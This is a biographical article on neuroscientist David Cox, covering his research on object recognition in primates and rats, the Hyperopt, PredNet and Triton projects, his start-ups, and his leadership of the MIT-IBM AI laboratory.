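# David Cox: from Harvard neuroscience professor to head of AI models at IBM Research

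## Career in outline and research on how brains recognise objects

David D. Cox is a computational neuroscientist who ran a laboratory at Harvard University before moving to IBM in 2018. He became IBM's vice president for AI models in 2023. Computational neuroscience studies the brain as a system that processes information. Cox studied how animals recognise objects by sight and how to build machines that do the same. He is not Sir David Cox (1924–2022), the British statistician who devised the proportional hazards model for survival data.

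The dates in this table follow the CV that Cox gave to the US Congress.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2000 | A.B. in biology and psychology, Harvard |
| 2007 | Ph.D. in neuroscience, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 2007–2012 | Fellow, Rowland Institute at Harvard |
| 2012–2017 | Assistant professor of molecular and cellular biology and of computer science, Harvard |
| 2017–2019 | John L. Loeb Associate Professor of Natural Sciences and Engineering and Applied Sciences, Harvard |
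| From February 2018 | IBM director, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab |
| From March 2023 | Vice president, AI models, IBM Research (by April 2026, vice president, AI Foundations) |

The Rowland Institute gives 2010 as the end of the fellowship, while the CV gives 2012. The later date is better because an undated profile from Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, *David Cox Seeks Order in the Chaos of Fleeting Images*, describes a five-year Rowland appointment after his 2007 doctorate and introduces him as a new assistant professor who had brought his equipment over from there. Cox was already on leave from Harvard in February 2018, so 2019 probably marks the formal end of his appointment. IBM Research's biography of him also notes that his Harvard laboratory released widely used software and that he co-founded several start-ups.

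Cox has worked with neural networks throughout his career. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of the connections from data. At IBM, his main subject became the language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. An open model is one whose weights (the learned connection strengths) anyone may download; some developers also disclose the training data and code.

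### The problem of invariance

Invariant object recognition means recognising an object as the same despite changes in its position, size, angle or lighting. People do it effortlessly in a fraction of a second, which hides how hard it is. A coffee cup can cast infinitely many different images on the retina, and a viewer almost never gets the same one twice. Cox took up the problem as the first graduate student of James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist who was a new member of MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research in 2002.

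In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) describe the difficulty of recognising objects in geometrical terms. About a million nerve cells carry the retina's output to the brain. If each cell's firing rate is plotted on its own axis, the response to a single glimpse is one point in a space of about a million dimensions. If a face turns slightly, the point moves slightly. All the points that this face could produce form a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold. Each face has its own manifold, and to tell two people apart the brain has to work out which manifold the point lies on.

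A single neuron can make only simple decisions. Roughly speaking, it multiplies each input *r* by a weight *w* and fires if the sum *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, this rule is a flat cut through the space, with "Joe" on one side and everybody else on the other. No flat cut works at the retina, because the surfaces are folded into each other like two crumpled sheets of paper. The surfaces do not cross, so all the information that separates Joe from Sam is there, but in a form that such a simple rule cannot use. On this view, successive areas of the visual cortex gradually flatten the surfaces and pull them apart, until a flat cut can separate them in inferotemporal cortex, the part of the primate brain whose neurons respond to whole objects.

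DiCarlo's group and its collaborators had good evidence for that last step. A linear classifier (a program that makes this kind of flat cut) could identify an object's category from the firing of about 200 inferotemporal neurons, despite changes in the object's position and size. The same classifier failed on an equally large simulated population of neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The article's picture of two untangled faces is weaker evidence, because DiCarlo and Cox drew it from 500 simulated neurons with response properties based on recordings. It shows that such properties would be enough to untangle the faces, but they admitted that nobody yet knew how to produce those properties from real images.

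Inferotemporal neurons tolerate only limited changes in where and how an object appears. Textbooks treated full tolerance as the ideal, but DiCarlo and Cox argued that limited tolerance is an advantage. A population of partly tolerant neurons can separate objects while preserving information about their position and orientation that perfectly invariant neurons would lose.

### Experiments on learning

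DiCarlo and Cox suggested that the brain might learn to flatten these surfaces partly by using the timing of images. Two images that follow each other within a fraction of a second usually come from the same object, so the brain could learn which images belong together by linking those that arrive in quick succession. Other theorists had proposed the idea before them. Cox, Philip Meier, Nadja Oertelt and DiCarlo had already tested a version of it on people in *"Breaking" Position-Invariant Object Recognition* (2005). That paper became a chapter of Cox's doctoral thesis, *Reverse Engineering Object Recognition* (2007), which describes all the methods.

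The experiment used saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes from one point to another, during which people are effectively blind. When the eyes jump to a cup that was off to one side, its image moves from the edge of the retina to the centre, and the brain could learn from this that both images show the same object. If the brain does learn this way, swapping one object for another during the jump should teach it to treat the two as the same.

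Twelve people took part in each of three versions of the experiment. They saw six "greebles", artificial objects grouped into three pairs, with only subtle differences within each pair. During the exposure phase, a participant looked at a central point until an object appeared 6 degrees to the left or right, then looked at the object and judged whether it was the same as in the previous trial. An eye tracker sampled the participant's gaze 250 times a second. For one pair, the computer swapped the object for its partner while the eyes were moving towards it, but only when it appeared on the right. For another pair, it did so only on the left, and it never swapped objects in the third pair. No participant reported noticing a swap.

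Participants then took a test in which they kept their eyes still. An object flashed at one side for 150 milliseconds, and after a 300-millisecond gap either the same object or its partner appeared at the centre. Participants answered "same" or "different". They confused the two objects in a pair more often across positions where the computer had swapped them than across positions where it had not. The effect appeared after two days of exposure with 240 to 400 swaps (p = 0.0082) and after a single session with 120 to 180 (p = 0.022).

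In the third version, twelve new participants saw the same images at the same places on the retina and with the same timing, but without moving their eyes. They showed no effect, which suggests that the eye movement itself matters, though a null result from twelve people is weak evidence.

Cox and his co-authors acknowledged that the main effect was small, and they found it only for objects that looked much alike. The p-values are also one-tailed, meaning that they test for a difference in the predicted direction only. A two-tailed test would double them, leaving the single-session result just under the customary 0.05. However, the two experiments pooled gave p = 0.0007. It is also a little surprising that less than an hour of odd experience had any effect after a lifetime of ordinary vision.

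Cox meanwhile recorded from neurons in monkeys. He and his joint first author, Davide Zoccolan, showed three monkeys two or three objects at once and found that many inferotemporal neurons responded with roughly the average of their responses to each object alone. This was far from the idealised account, in which a neuron's response to its preferred object is unaffected by other objects.

Cox and DiCarlo (2008) returned to the question of learning in *Does learned shape selectivity in inferior temporal cortex automatically generalize across retinal position?* They trained adult monkeys on a difficult task of telling new objects apart, showing them the objects at only one position on the retina. Inferotemporal neurons then distinguished the objects significantly better at that position than at a carefully matched one where the monkeys had never seen them. If tolerance to position were built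 in, the neurons' new ability to distinguish the objects should have carried over in full. Interspersed tests with other objects ruled out the explanation that the monkeys were paying more attention to the trained position.

Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology concludes from these studies "that invariance is learned". Cox and DiCarlo claimed only that, at least under some conditions, full transfer between positions is not automatic. Both studies used adults, so they do not show how much tolerance to position infants start with, but they do show that experience can alter it. Later work from the same group strengthened the evidence for this. In *Unsupervised learning of invariant object representation in primate visual cortex*, a doctoral thesis that DiCarlo supervised, Li (2011) reported that altered visual experience rapidly reshaped the position tolerance of inferotemporal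 neurons.

### A misleading benchmark

If recognition is hard because each object can produce many different images, a fair test of a machine has to include that variety. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) found in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* that a leading test, Caltech101, did not. It contained 9,144 photographs in 101 categories, plus one category of backgrounds. Guessing would get less than 1% right, and the best systems had passed 60%, which looked like progress.

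Nicolas Pinto, the first author, and his colleagues tested a model that should have done badly, because it imitated only V1 and had no mechanism for coping with objects that move, turn or change size. It passed each picture through 96 filters, each responding to stripes of a particular orientation and width, and fed the results to a linear classifier. The model scored 61% with 15 training pictures per category and 67% with 30, as well as or better than most of the published systems. A linear classifier working on the raw pixels scored 16% and 17%.

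They then built a test that looked much easier, with two categories, cars and planes, rendered from three-dimensional models. This time they controlled how much the position, size and angle varied. As the variation grew, the V1 model's score fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Raising the number of training pictures from 100 to 1,530 per category hardly helped. The model had probably done well earlier because Caltech101's photographers had framed their subjects and because certain backgrounds tended to appear with certain categories, so a program could score well without recognising objects in any useful sense. The argument is convincing because the same model was used in both tests. It does not show that the rival systems also scored well without recognising objects, since Pinto and colleagues did not run those on the cars and planes.

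They proposed using synthetic pictures and increasing the variation step by step as models improved. *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation* (2016) took a similar approach. It tested 89 people and two deep convolutional networks (many-layered neural networks that apply the same small filters all over a picture), controlling position, size and rotation separately. The people and networks largely agreed on which changes were hard.

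By then such networks were the best available models for recognising objects in natural images. DiCarlo and Cox had predicted in 2007 that a robust machine solution and a satisfying account of the brain's solution would arrive almost together, but the machine solution came first. As late as 2017 the neuroscientist Nicole Rust wrote that nobody fully understood how brains recognise objects (Rust (2017), in *Do rats see like we see?*). Later work also drew on the V1 model. Cox's publication list includes a 2020 paper, with DiCarlo and others, in which a simulated V1 at the front of a neural network made it more robust to perturbed images.

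### From monkeys to rats

To find out when in life invariance develops, Cox needed to control what a young animal sees. Infant monkeys depend on their mothers, and they are expensive and hard to train. Rats breed quickly, and biologists have many more tools for intervening in a rodent's brain. "The rodent gives us a chance to reboot," he told his Harvard department. The objection was that rats see poorly and rely on whiskers and smell, and most vision scientists doubted that they had the machinery for recognising objects. The only earlier study to test this directly had concluded that its rats were using simple cues, such as the brightness of the lower half of the screen.

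Zoccolan, Oertelt and colleagues (2009) tested this in *A rodent model for the study of invariant visual object recognition*, using six rats and two computer-drawn objects, each with three lobes. Zoccolan and Oertelt shared first authorship. Cox, by then at the Rowland Institute, was the corresponding author and helped run and analyse the experiments. A rat put its head through a hole and licked a central sensor to bring up one of the objects. It then licked a tube on the left for one object or on the right for the other, and a correct answer earned flavoured milk.

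The rats first learned the task with a single view of each object, until they got at least 70% right. Next they practised with objects that either shrank or turned by up to 60 degrees either way, but never both at once. The researchers then tested them on combinations of six sizes and nine rotations, which made 54 views of each object, 40 of them new to the rats. For some of these, the rats received neither milk nor any signal that they were right, so that they could not learn the answers during the test.

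The rats recognised nearly all the new combinations well above chance, including on the very first presentation, and did not improve with repetition. They had trouble only with small objects, as expected given their eyesight. Five of the rats were then tested under 15 new lighting conditions, again without reward, and scored about 75% overall. They beat chance in every condition except the darkest picture with the lowest contrast. They also coped with objects tilted up or down by 10 or 20 degrees.

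Zoccolan and colleagues found that, pixel by pixel, two views of the same object differed almost twice as much as the two objects did when shown at the same size and angle, so matching crude patterns of light and dark would have misled the rats. The researchers thought it likely, however, that the rats relied on some distinctive part of each object, and they did not claim that rats use the same neural machinery as primates. The experiment also used only two objects, while a person knows thousands.

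Later work has largely confirmed the main finding and put limits on it. In *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* (2015), Zoccolan reviewed evidence that rats spontaneously treat different views of an object as alike and can use several features of its shape at once. In *Object similarity affects the perceptual strategy underlying invariant visual object recognition in rats* (2015), Rosselli, Alemi and colleagues trained rats on two objects of similar structure and concluded that the rats' strategy depends on the objects. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* (2017), Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues recorded from a series of areas beside the rat's V1. Along that series, neurons carried progressively less information about basic image properties, and a representation that tolerated changes in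 the object emerged. Rust interpreted this as a hierarchy like the one in primates. Zoccolan was an author of all three papers and of the 2009 paper, so they are not fully independent of it.

*Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats* (2021) compares rats with neural networks on several tasks, including the 2009 one, and places the rats' invariance at about the level of a trained network's middle layers. This is more than a simple filter model could achieve, but well short of the abstraction that primates reach.

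## Software, companies and teaching from the Harvard laboratory

While some members of Cox's laboratory trained rats, others built computer models of vision and the software to run them. The four most notable projects were a search through thousands of vision models, the tuning program Hyperopt, the video-predicting network PredNet and the programming language Triton. Each had a lead author other than Cox. He was named last on the papers that introduced them, a position that in these fields usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the work. IBM Research credits "his lab" with starting Hyperopt and Triton, which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that he wrote them.

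### Screening thousands of vision models

A vision model inspired by the brain has many settings that neuroscience does not fix, such as the number of filters in each layer and how strongly neighbouring units suppress each other. When such a model does badly, its designers cannot tell whether the idea is wrong or they chose the wrong settings. In *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation*, Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009) borrowed a method from molecular biology in which researchers make thousands of variants, give them all a quick test and keep the best.

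Cox and his colleagues generated 7,500 models with random settings. Each had three layers of 16 to 256 filters, which it learned from video without labels. Whenever a filter matched a patch of the picture better than the other filters did, the program adjusted it to resemble that patch more closely. In some models, the filter that had matched best on the previous frame was also given an advantage on the next one. This is a version of the idea about image timing that Cox had tested on people. A third of the models learned from clips of the television series *Law & Order*, a third from computer-drawn cars and planes tumbling through space, and a third from tumbling boats.

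The researchers then froze the filters and had each model tell cars from planes across large changes in position, size, angle and background. In the *Law & Order* group, scores ranged from chance (50%) to above 80%. The five best models from each group went on to four more tests: new cars and planes, boats against animals, two computer-drawn faces, and photographs of two real people pasted onto random backgrounds. These models generally beat the simple V1 model from the 2008 benchmark study and five leading vision systems, even though some of the rival systems had filters tuned to each test. One model beat all six on every test. However, every test was a choice between only two options, and Pinto and his colleagues did not establish why the best models worked.

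Good models turned up about once in 500 tries, so the search needed a lot of computing power. It took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles, whose Cell processor does many calculations at once. The researchers estimated that ordinary software on conventional processors of the same total price would have taken more than two years. They also wrote a version for NVIDIA's graphics chips (GPUs), which suit this work because a program can apply the same filter to many parts of a picture independently.

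### Hyperopt

James Bergstra, a researcher at the Rowland Institute, led the laboratory's work on choosing hyperparameters, the settings of a learning system that are fixed before training, such as its number of layers. The aim was to improve on random search, which wastes most of its trials. In *Making a Science of Model Search*, Bergstra, Yamins and Cox (2012) argued that it makes little sense to ask how good a model is on a set of data, because researchers can measure only the best version that a particular search finds in a given time. If they tune by hand, a new method may look better only because its inventor spent longer tuning it.

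The paper appeared at a conference in 2013, and the free software became Hyperopt. A user describes the possible settings and supplies a function that scores each combination. The program records every trial and selects the next combination to try. Some settings apply only when others have certain values. For example, the settings for a third layer matter only if the network has at least three layers. The search space in the paper had more than 200 hyperparameters.

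Hyperopt's best-known search method is the tree-structured Parzen estimator. Bergstra had published it in 2011 with three other researchers, and Cox was not among them. It works as follows:

1. Run some trials with random settings.
2. Split the trials into a small "good" group with the best scores and a "bad" group with the rest.
3. For each hyperparameter, estimate how often each value *x* occurs in the good group, *ℓ*(*x*), and in the bad group, *g*(*x*).
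4. Try next the value with the highest ratio *ℓ*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), add the result to the record and repeat from step 2.

Suppose that 40 trials have tested networks with one, two or three layers, and that the best 10 count as good.

| Layers | Good trials | Bad trials | *ℓ* | *g* | *ℓ*/*g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |

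The method tries three layers next. Two layers produced more good trials, but only because the search had tried that value twice as often.

For settings that vary continuously, the method fits smooth curves instead of counting. In the paper, it began with 50 random trials. The good group was the best √*T*/4 of *T* trials, or five out of 400, a much smaller share than in this example. The method's main weakness is that it treats each hyperparameter separately, although the best filter size may well depend on the number of layers. Bergstra and his co-authors called it "conspicuously deficient" in this respect.

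They compared it with random search on three tasks. It scored 84.5% on the test pictures when deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, against 79.2% for 2,000 random trials. An earlier random search by Pinto and Cox had reached 84.1% but took 15,000 trials, while the new method found its best model within 750, so the gain over that search was mostly in speed. The method scored 86.5% when naming 83 celebrities from their photographs, against 81.0% for random search and 85.2% for the best earlier system. After roughly a day on six GPUs, it scored 78.8% on small pictures of ten kinds of object, about the same as the 79.1% that experts had achieved by hand.

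The comparison still involved some hand-tuning. The researchers had set the search method's own parameters by watching how it did on the first task, which they admitted was "something of a departure from the spirit of this research".

### PredNet

In all these models, information flowed one way, from the picture to the answer. The brain also has many connections running back from higher visual areas to lower ones. According to the theory of predictive coding, these connections carry predictions of what the lower areas are about to receive, and the lower areas send up only the errors in those predictions.

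*Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016) describes PredNet, a neural network built on this principle. William Lotter was the lead author, and all three researchers were then at Harvard. They trained the network to predict the next frame of a video, which requires no human labels because the next frame is itself the right answer.

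Each layer contains units with a memory of earlier frames. They combine this memory with the layer's last error and with signals from the layer above, and use the result to predict the layer's next input. The network then subtracts the prediction *Â* from the actual input *A* and keeps the positive and negative errors apart:

*E* = [max(0, *A* − *Â*), max(0, *Â* − *A*)]

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the network predicted 0.5, the two errors are 0.3 and 0. If the network predicted 0.9, they are 0 and 0.1. Only these errors go up through a set of filters to become the next layer's input, so a perfect prediction would send nothing up.

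Training reduces the errors, but not necessarily in every layer. The version that predicted video best was trained only on the error in the lowest layer, which handles pixels. Its higher layers did not have to predict their own inputs accurately, so the theory describes that network's wiring better than it describes what all its layers learned.

Lotter and his co-authors trained PredNet on about 41,000 frames from a car driving in Germany and tested it on dashboard videos from Los Angeles. Its mean squared error was 0.00313, compared with 0.00795 for repeating the last frame. A similar network that passed its full activity upward instead of its errors scored 0.00367, which suggests that sending only the errors helped modestly. PredNet did worse than a rival system on videos of people moving, but the researchers had not adjusted PredNet's hyperparameters for that task.

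PredNet's internal activity also contained information about a car's steering angle, though nobody had trained the network to find it. A simple linear readout of that activity, trained on 25,000 labelled examples, estimated the angle with a mean squared error of 2.14 squared degrees. A network built to estimate steering angles and trained on 396,000 examples had an error of about 4, but it used only one frame at a time, while PredNet used ten.

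Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018), in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*, then compared the network with recordings from monkeys. The final version appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A neural network trained for prediction mimics diverse features of biological neurons and perception* (2020). They reported several similarities:

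- Many neurons in the visual cortex fire briefly when a picture appears and again when it vanishes. PredNet's units did the same.
- Some neurons respond less to a long bar than to a short one, and this effect weakens when researchers cool the next visual area to silence it. Cutting the equivalent feedback in PredNet also weakened it.
- After monkeys had seen pairs of pictures in a fixed order hundreds of times, their inferotemporal neurons responded more strongly when the second picture was unexpected. After similar training, the error units in PredNet's top layer responded about twice as strongly to unexpected pictures.
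- When a light flashes beside a moving object, people see the flash lagging behind, even if the two are level. PredNet's predicted frames showed a similar lag.

Error units should respond to surprises, because that is what they measure. More interestingly, the units holding the network's memory also responded more strongly to surprises, by 18% to 30%. The evidence was weaker for illusory contours, the edges people see where none exist, because the network's preference for them was statistically significant in only half of the comparisons. Theorists had already proposed prediction as the explanation for several of these effects, so the matches are less surprising than their number suggests. Lotter and his co-authors claimed only that a network like PredNet can produce the effects, and said that the brain need not be built the same way.

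### Triton

GPUs made this research possible, but they are hard to program. A function that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, and thousands of threads (parallel strands of a program) may run it at once. Chip makers supply fast kernels for standard operations such as multiplying matrices. Researchers who invented a new operation had to accept slow code or write their own kernel, which took expert knowledge. Philippe Tillet, a doctoral student at Harvard, had worked with Cox on programs that tune kernels automatically. According to NVIDIA's short profile *Philippe Tillet*, he started Triton in 2018 out of frustration at how hard these tuning programs were to write.

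*Triton* (2019), by Tillet, Kung and Cox, presented a programming language and a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a chip. H. T. Kung was at Harvard, and Cox listed both Harvard and IBM as affiliations. A Triton programmer writes instructions for a whole block of data, which the paper calls a tile. CUDA, NVIDIA's usual system for programming GPUs, instead requires the programmer to write instructions for a single thread and coordinate it with the others.

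To add two lists of 1,000 numbers in blocks of 512, for example, Triton starts two copies of the kernel, one for positions 0 to 511 and one for positions 512 to 1,023. The lists end at position 999, so the programmer adds a mask that makes the second copy ignore the last 24 positions. Each copy loads its blocks, adds them and stores the result, and the compiler divides the work among threads.

Addition is easy in CUDA too, but Triton's method is more useful for harder operations, such as multiplying large matrices. Each copy of the kernel computes one tile of the answer by loading matching tiles of the two inputs, multiplying them and adding the product to a running total. A GPU has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, so speed depends on moving data between them as rarely as possible. Triton's compiler selects what to keep in the fast memory, groups neighbouring reads and makes threads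 wait for each other where necessary.

On an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1070, Triton generally matched NVIDIA's own library at multiplying matrices, and both passed 90% of the chip's peak speed on some tasks. Most competing languages were two to three times slower. NVIDIA's library was faster on some of the matrices used in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The paper reports tests on only this chip and leaves support for tensor cores, the specialised matrix hardware in newer GPUs, to later work.

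Tillet finished his doctorate in 2020 and joined OpenAI, where he continued to develop Triton. OpenAI released version 1.0 on 28 July 2021. Tillet had written the original paper at Harvard, though SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new AI programming language for creating neural networks* (2021) attributed it to an "OpenAI scientist". The new version let people write kernels in Python, which is more widely used than the C-like language in the paper. OpenAI reported that about 25 lines were enough to multiply matrices at peak speed. At that point Triton ran only on NVIDIA's GPUs.

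Triton has since become a standard tool in AI. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) names two prominent users: vLLM, which runs language models, and FlashAttention, a library that speeds up one of these models' main calculations. Triton also has a version for Intel's GPUs, although *Xe-Forge* (2026) notes that programmers still have to retune kernels for them. PyTorch's *FBTriton Infra* explains that Meta keeps its own copy of Triton for features and urgent fixes that it cannot get from the main version, which OpenAI still maintains.

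Meta has also written extensions called TLX, which give programmers back some of the detailed control over the chip that Triton removed. Simpson (2026) announced in *TorchTLX* on 1 December 2026 that kernels written with TLX now work with the compiler of PyTorch, a popular framework for building neural networks, on both NVIDIA and AMD chips. Triton probably has the widest practical use today of anything that came out of Cox's laboratory, and most of its development happened after Tillet left Harvard.

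### DeepHealth and Perceptive Automata

Cox also co-founded two companies while at Harvard. DeepHealth, founded in 2017, develops software that helps radiologists read medical images. That year he published a paper with Lotter and G. Sorensen on classifying mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Cox lists his role there as ending in 2018, the year he joined IBM. RadNet, a large American chain of radiology centres, bought DeepHealth in 2020.

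Cox's biographies disagree about whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved or cleared DeepHealth's products. His CV says that the company "received FDA approval for its first mammography product in 2021", while IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab both describe its products as "FDA-cleared". The FDA clears a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and it approves high-risk devices after a more demanding review of their safety and effectiveness. Software that helps radiologists read mammograms normally goes through clearance, so "cleared" is very probably right.

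Perceptive Automata, founded in 2015, worked on getting self-driving cars to judge what the people around them intend to do, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross, which human drivers can often tell at a glance. Cox had already published research on using measurements of human vision to improve computer vision. According to his CV, the company raised more than $20 million from investors including Toyota Ventures, and the World Economic Forum named it a Technology Pioneer in 2019. Cox's role there had also ended in 2018.

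### Awards and an online course

Cox received Google Faculty Research Awards in 2010 and 2014, and the Richard and Susan Smith Family Award for Excellence in Biomedical Research in 2013. Harvard gave him the Roslyn Abramson Award for undergraduate teaching in 2017. He had also earned certificates of distinction in teaching there in 2000 and 2001.

Cox reached his largest audience online through *The Fundamentals of Neuroscience*, one of Harvard's first massive open online courses, which he created. He and several education researchers also used it to study online teaching. In one randomised trial, they tested whether giving students a laboratory kit to use at home changed their attitudes and results. On his CV, Cox puts enrolment at "well over half a million students" and describes the class as the most widely taken neuroscience course ever. Enrolment includes everyone who signs up, though,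 and most people who join such courses do not finish them.

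## Directing the MIT-IBM laboratory and IBM's language models

In September 2017, IBM committed $240 million over ten years to a joint AI laboratory with MIT. According to the announcement, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab would bring together more than 100 scientists, professors and students, publish its work, and encourage people at MIT to found companies based on its inventions. IBM hired Cox as its first director of the laboratory in February 2018.

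Cox has given two accounts of why he took the job. In Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs*, an interview from the month of his appointment, he said that IBM saw the laboratory as an investment in the wider research community. He also valued the ten-year commitment, which left time to look for more than incremental progress. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, an interview from 2026, he said that even while he was a professor, industry increasingly dominated AI because the research had become so expensive. The laboratory let him stay connected to academia and build something new at his old university. The second account is more specific, and it fits what his Harvard group could afford, since the group had run its search for vision models on games consoles.

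### Deep learning and structured reasoning

In 2018 Cox thought that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would not be enough on its own. He told Xconomy that many systems seemed to detect a dog from the texture of its fur. He wanted systems that could also represent a dog's parts, how they fit together and move, and what the dog might do next. The best systems also needed huge amounts of carefully labelled data, which many businesses do not have.

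His preferred remedy was neural-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older kinds of programs that reason using explicit symbols and logic. For example, a network might turn a picture into a list of objects with their colours and positions, and a program would then use the list to answer questions. Cox called this one of the laboratory's most promising areas in *A Glimpse of A.I.'s Future?*, Xconomy's review of the laboratory's first year. Researchers, including some from the laboratory, had just reported near-perfect accuracy with such a hybrid on certain reasoning tasks involving images. It needed less training data than usual, and people could follow its steps more easily.

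The biggest advance of the following years came from language models, which avoided the shortage of labels much as PredNet had, by learning to predict the next piece of their own training data. Cox told IBM Research in 2026 that the laboratory's early work had been a speculative search across many technologies, including generative AI, and that it was now clear which bets had paid off. MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Who we are* still lists neuro-symbolic AI among his priorities.

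### How the laboratory works

Researchers at MIT and IBM propose projects together, and the laboratory's leaders from both sides decide which to fund. The first projects were one-year explorations, some of which were expected to grow. They covered algorithms, applications, the physics of AI (such as new hardware) and "shared prosperity", meaning AI's effects on society and its uses for social good. The leaders approved 49 of the 186 proposals from the first call. Cox told Xconomy that he relied "heavily" on advice from IBM's business units, more for their knowledge of hard problems than for profit.

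In one early project, Aude Oliva of MIT and Dan Gutfreund of IBM led work on Moments in Time, according to Murphy (2018) in *Artificial intelligence in action*. This was a collection of short videos for teaching computers to recognise actions such as opening. A person can see that a door, a book and a yawning dog are all opening, but computer models could not. In another project, Pin-Yu Chen of IBM and Luca Daniel of MIT developed ways to guarantee that a neural network would withstand specific attacks, according to RE-WORK's *The Shared History and Vision Behind the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*.

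The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* (2026) still requires each team to have one lead researcher from MIT and one from IBM, and all other members must come from one of the two institutions. Projects last a year, with expected budgets of $150,000 to $300,000. Applicants write a five-page plan with milestones, and successful teams submit a short final report and help review other proposals.

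Other companies can pay to join. The first four were Samsung, the medical device maker Boston Scientific, the construction technology firm Nexplore and the financial data provider Refinitiv. By then the laboratory had 70 projects, each with at least one person from MIT and one from IBM. In Xconomy's *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says*, Cox said that members' money might eventually double the original investment, but he would not say how much they were paying. He wanted a few closely involved members. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2021-2022 Annual Report* (2022), which Cox and Oliva introduced, describes graduate students working on problems that members had brought.

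Cox and four colleagues discussed such partnerships in *Experiences and Insights for Collaborative Industry-Academic Research in Artificial Intelligence* (Amini, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an article for *AI Magazine*. They considered what success means to a company and to a university, and how to organise research so that both achieve it. They drew on the MIT-IBM laboratory, IBM's AI Horizons Network of university partnerships and the MIT Quest for Intelligence. It is an insiders' account, since Cox, Oliva and Antonio Torralba had all helped to run the laboratory. Cox's own explanation in 2026 was that IBM had put researchers close to MIT instead of only sending money, and that ten years was long enough to build relationships.

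The laboratory's work has shifted more towards products. In 2018 Cox wanted "new paradigms for artificial intelligence". According to MIT's *Creating AI that matters*, most of the laboratory's more recent work is meant for features or products for IBM and the member companies, or for other practical uses. Cox regards the short path from research to customers as a strength, and says the laboratory still makes some exploratory and contrarian bets.

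### MIT counterparts and the new name

Cox's first counterpart was Torralba, a computer vision expert. MIT News reported in *New leadership for MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* that MIT had appointed him as its director of the laboratory on 20 September 2017. MIT News described Oliva as the laboratory's MIT executive director in June 2018, when MIT chose Torralba to lead the Quest for Intelligence. MIT's annual report for 2020 lists Oliva and Cox as the laboratory's joint leaders, and they still direct the laboratory together.

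On 29 April 2026, IBM and MIT renamed the laboratory the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and widened its scope to AI, algorithms and quantum computing. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026) looks ahead to another decade of work but gives no new funding figure. The laboratory had funded a few mostly theoretical quantum computing projects from the start. Cox cautions that ordinary chips are hard to beat for most tasks, but says quantum computers could solve certain classes of problem that would otherwise take impossibly long.

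For 2017 to 2026, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* lists more than 210 projects, over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, 61 patent disclosures and 54 innovations that member companies put to use. These figures measure the laboratory's activity better than its influence. They cover the work of more than 150 MIT faculty members and 200 IBM researchers, so only a small part of it is Cox's own research.

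### A simulated visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, by Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), brought Cox's neuroscience directly into his work at IBM. Cox was the fifth of six authors, his former supervisor DiCarlo was the last, and the laboratory helped fund the work. The paper addressed a weakness of image-recognition networks. An attacker can make a network name the wrong object by designing a change to the picture that is too small for people to see.

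The researchers first compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaques' V1. The better a network's activity predicted the neurons' responses, the better it withstood weak attacks (a correlation of 0.85). They then replaced the first stage of a standard network with a simulation of V1, which processed each picture in three steps:

1. A bank of 512 fixed filters responded to stripes, like the filters in the 2008 V1 model. The researchers drew the new filters' properties from measurements of real neurons instead of letting the network learn them.
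2. Half of the filters imitated "simple" cells, which respond to a stripe in a particular position. The other half imitated "complex" cells, which care less about its exact position.
3. The simulation added random noise with a variance equal to each unit's average response, because real neurons respond a little differently each time. A unit averaging 0.25 would therefore get noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

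The rest of the network learned in the usual way from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This table gives the percentage of pictures that each version of the ResNet50 network identified correctly. The attackers knew the network's inner workings. The corruptions were ordinary ones such as blur, noise and bad weather.

| Version | Clean pictures | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
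| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained on attacked pictures | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| Trained on noisy and restyled pictures | 74.1 | 17.3 | 52.6 |
| Simulated V1 | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

The simulated V1 gave almost as much protection against attacks as training on attacked pictures, and it reduced accuracy on clean pictures much less. However, it raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by only 1.2 points. The attacks were also very weak, and accuracy eventually fell to zero as Dapello and colleagues made them stronger.

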